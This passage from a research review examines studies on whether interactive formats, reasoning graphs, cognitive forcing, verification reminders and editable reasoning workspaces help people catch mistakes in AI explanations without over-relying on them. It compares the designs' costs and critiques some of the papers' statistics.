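|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
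| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column of results is hard to interpret, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups. The second column is better evidence, because students had to find the mistake. Students using each of the three interactive formats did significantly better on this measure than those reading plain text.

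According to the abstract, the interactive formats were also faster, but none differed significantly from plain text in time. The paper does report a significant overall difference in time. However, it gives identical test results for accuracy, locating mistakes and time, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors.

Students tested by Lim and colleagues found fewer errors when the reasoning began with a plan, so better layout doesn't always help. The formats here kept the numbers from the problem in view, which may have made the sums easier to redo. But each format combined several features, so the experiment can't show which feature helped. Each student saw only one correct solution, so there is also little evidence on whether the formats caused false alarms.

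### Graphs for verbal and visual puzzles

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *GRAPHIONALE* that a graph can also make judgments worse. Their system turns an AI's argument into a map of short statements. Colored lines show which statements support a conclusion and which count against it, and readers can expand a branch or hover over a statement to see the full text.

The team compared these maps with ordinary text containing the same information. About half of the 204 American participants solved verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects. The rest solved visual puzzles, in which they had to complete a pattern of shapes. Everyone answered each question, then saw the AI's argument and could change their answer. The argument supported a wrong answer on 5 of the 15 questions.

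On verbal puzzles, people who saw graphs followed wrong arguments 14.4 percentage points less often than people who read text. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where the difference was 19.9 points. The study found no clear benefit on the easy puzzles, but it could have missed a benefit because each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong argument.

On visual puzzles, people who saw graphs rejected right answers 18.6 points more often. When the argument was wrong, they were also 23.3 points less likely to give the right answer instead. Wang and colleagues describe this as worse "trust calibration", though they measured which answers people accepted, not how confident people were.

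The difference probably depends on the kind of mistakes the AI made. The team checked a sample of its arguments for wrong answers and found that those for verbal puzzles mostly drew a wrong conclusion from correct facts. A graph can expose this kind of mistake because it shows which facts are supposed to support each conclusion. Arguments for the visual puzzles more often described shapes that weren't there. Readers had to check these claims against the picture, and the graph didn't point to any part of it.

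The clearest change with graphs of visual puzzles was that people rejected more right arguments. The paper suggests that the graphs gave people a false sense of understanding and made bad reasoning more credible, but in that case people should have followed more wrong arguments. They also spent less time on each puzzle with graphs than with text (28.2 seconds compared with 36.7). Some may have given up on relating the graph to the picture and kept their first answer.

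People preferred the format that worked less well for them. On verbal puzzles, they found graphs less satisfying and harder to use than text. One person wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic". Graphs may have helped precisely by making mistakes too obvious to ignore. On visual puzzles, people found graphs more satisfying, engaging and helpful than text.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

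Cognitive forcing makes people think before they use an AI's explanation, without changing the explanation itself. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) took the idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to avoid hasty diagnoses, and introduced it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

In one study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a good replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the simple designs, people saw its advice and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people either answer first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or press a button to see it.

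When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% with the simple ones. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with the forcing designs and 8% with the simple ones. But people who had no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing removed only part of the harm from bad advice. *AI Knows Best?* also found that people who saw no AI suggestions made the wrong decision less often than those who saw a wrong one in any format.

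Forcing also had a cost when the AI was right. Overall accuracy in choosing the ingredient was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since the AI was right three-quarters of the time, these figures imply that people's accuracy on those questions was about 67% with forcing and 72% without:

Forcing: 0.25 × 0.27 + 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 57%

Simple: 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × 0.72 ≈ 56%

The abstract says that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64, but they found the task no more difficult, and the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were small enough to be due to chance. The abstract's claim is based mostly on a correlation between liking or trusting the system more and doing worse when it was wrong.

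Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking. This was true for the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, but the two groups gained about the same when choosing the ingredient alone. The graphs of verbal puzzles seem to have a similar limit, since only people who enjoyed effortful thinking clearly followed fewer wrong arguments when shown the graphs.

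### Later tests with language models

Answering first doesn't stop people from accepting a language model's mistakes. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two hard LSAT questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars, both before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Half of the LSAT advice was wrong.

People got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right before the advice and 46.1% after it. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, they would have reached 62.1%.

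The team also tested three changes to the advice. One added a reminder to verify the information, another highlighted words the model had generated with low confidence, and the third gave the argument without stating the answer. On the LSAT questions, highlighting words and leaving out the answer each made people keep their own answer more often when the advice was wrong, but people may also have ignored more good advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, and not for the jars. None of the changes significantly raised final scores. People also took significantly longer when the advice didn't state the answer.

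Answering a question before seeing an AI's advice protects people from bad advice mainly when they have good reason to believe their own answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered a question and then received advice from a consistently unhelpful model. The model persuaded them 61% of the time when they weren't confident in their first answer, but 21% of the time when they were very confident and had also received feedback showing that the model was unhelpful. People who can't solve a problem can only guess, so answering first probably helps least with the questions they most need help with.

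Forcing has also failed in some professional settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce how much AI recommendations influenced judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Another option is to ask people questions about the AI's reasoning. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plan for a writing task, such as analyzing product reviews, and the resulting draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

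According to the abstract, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered it missed fewer flaws than those who answered the "what if" question, but the difference from people who answered no question was not significant. The paper's statistical model links the assumptions question to lower accuracy. However, the model may have right and wrong judgments reversed, because it also shows people doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones, the opposite of the raw results. If so, the question helped more than the raw comparison suggests. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful.

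### A workspace for correcting the reasoning

Nathan Conklin and Chris North of Virginia Tech propose letting people correct the reasoning as well as check it. Their paper, *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, describes a program that stores each question and answer, along with any reasoning text the AI company provides, a graph of that reasoning, and the user's notes.

In their example, a user asks for the "brother animal" of a fox. The AI's reasoning includes the possibility that the question comes from a children's book. The user could mark that passage as a promising lead, exclude the rest and have the AI continue from the edited version. The program would keep the original conversation so the user could compare the two.

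The workspace would also suggest which steps to check first:

priority = uncertainty of the step × importance of the conclusions that depend on it

This could help with long traces, where Lee and colleagues found that most wrong steps don't contribute to the answer. But the program would have to work out the dependencies from the text, and the text may not match what influenced the model. Conklin and North present the formula as an idea to test.

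The current prototype only lets people view and navigate the reasoning. Editing it to change later answers remains a proposal. The team has begun comparing the workspace with ordinary chat and with chat that shows raw reasoning, but has not reported results from users. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes an earlier system that lets people view and change a model's reasoning. That system is meant for everyday decisions that may have no single right answer, which makes it hard to measure whether people rely on the AI appropriately.

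AI companies' rules may also limit what editing the reasoning can do. Users of OpenAI's models could correct only a summary. DeepSeek's users could edit the full trace, but its service ignores earlier reasoning in later requests unless the developer has given the model tools. Deleting a bad step in an ordinary DeepSeek chat would therefore not affect later answers. Even where editing works, the idea behind a deleted sentence may remain in an earlier answer.

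### Comparing the designs

These studies used different tasks and comparison groups, so the sizes of their effects can't be used to rank the designs.

| Design | What improved | For whom and on which task | Cost in time | Would it work with summaries alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2% | American adults, hard factual questions | About 11 seconds more when the AI was right, 30 when it was wrong | Yes |
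| Interactive formats (Zhou and colleagues) | Wrong steps located rose from 66.1% to between 79.3% and 85.2% | Undergraduates, school math | No clear difference | Only for mistakes the summary keeps |
| Graphs, verbal puzzles (Wang and colleagues) | People followed wrong arguments 14.4 points less often | Mainly people who enjoy effortful thinking, hard puzzles | No clear difference | Only for mistakes the summary keeps |
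| Graphs, visual puzzles (Wang and colleagues) | Nothing, and people rejected more right answers | American adults, patterns of shapes | 8.5 seconds less | No benefit to preserve |
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Overreliance fell from 64% to 48% | American online workers, choosing an ingredient | 30 seconds in the version with a wait | Yes |
| Reminder to verify (Bo and colleagues) | A better balance between following good and bad advice | American online workers, LSAT questions only | One more sentence to read | Yes |
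| Question about assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Fewer missed flaws than with a "what if" question | British and American adults, plans for writing tasks | At least one extra question per task | Yes, if the summary includes the plan |
| Shared workspace (Conklin and North) | No results yet | Not yet known | Not yet known | For viewing, but correcting the reasoning needs the full text |

Links, reminders and answering first don't depend on reasoning text, so a company could use them while keeping its traces private. It could also use two-sided explanations, which a separate model can write. Highlighting contradictions is riskier with summaries, because the summarizer may keep only one of two conflicting statements.

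The studies of graphs and interactive formats also didn't test raw traces. Zhou and colleagues used solutions of four to seven steps. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write arguments for answers the team had already chosen, so these were post-hoc explanations. A graph of a real trace could have hundreds of steps, and participants in the verbal-puzzle study already complained about too many branches.
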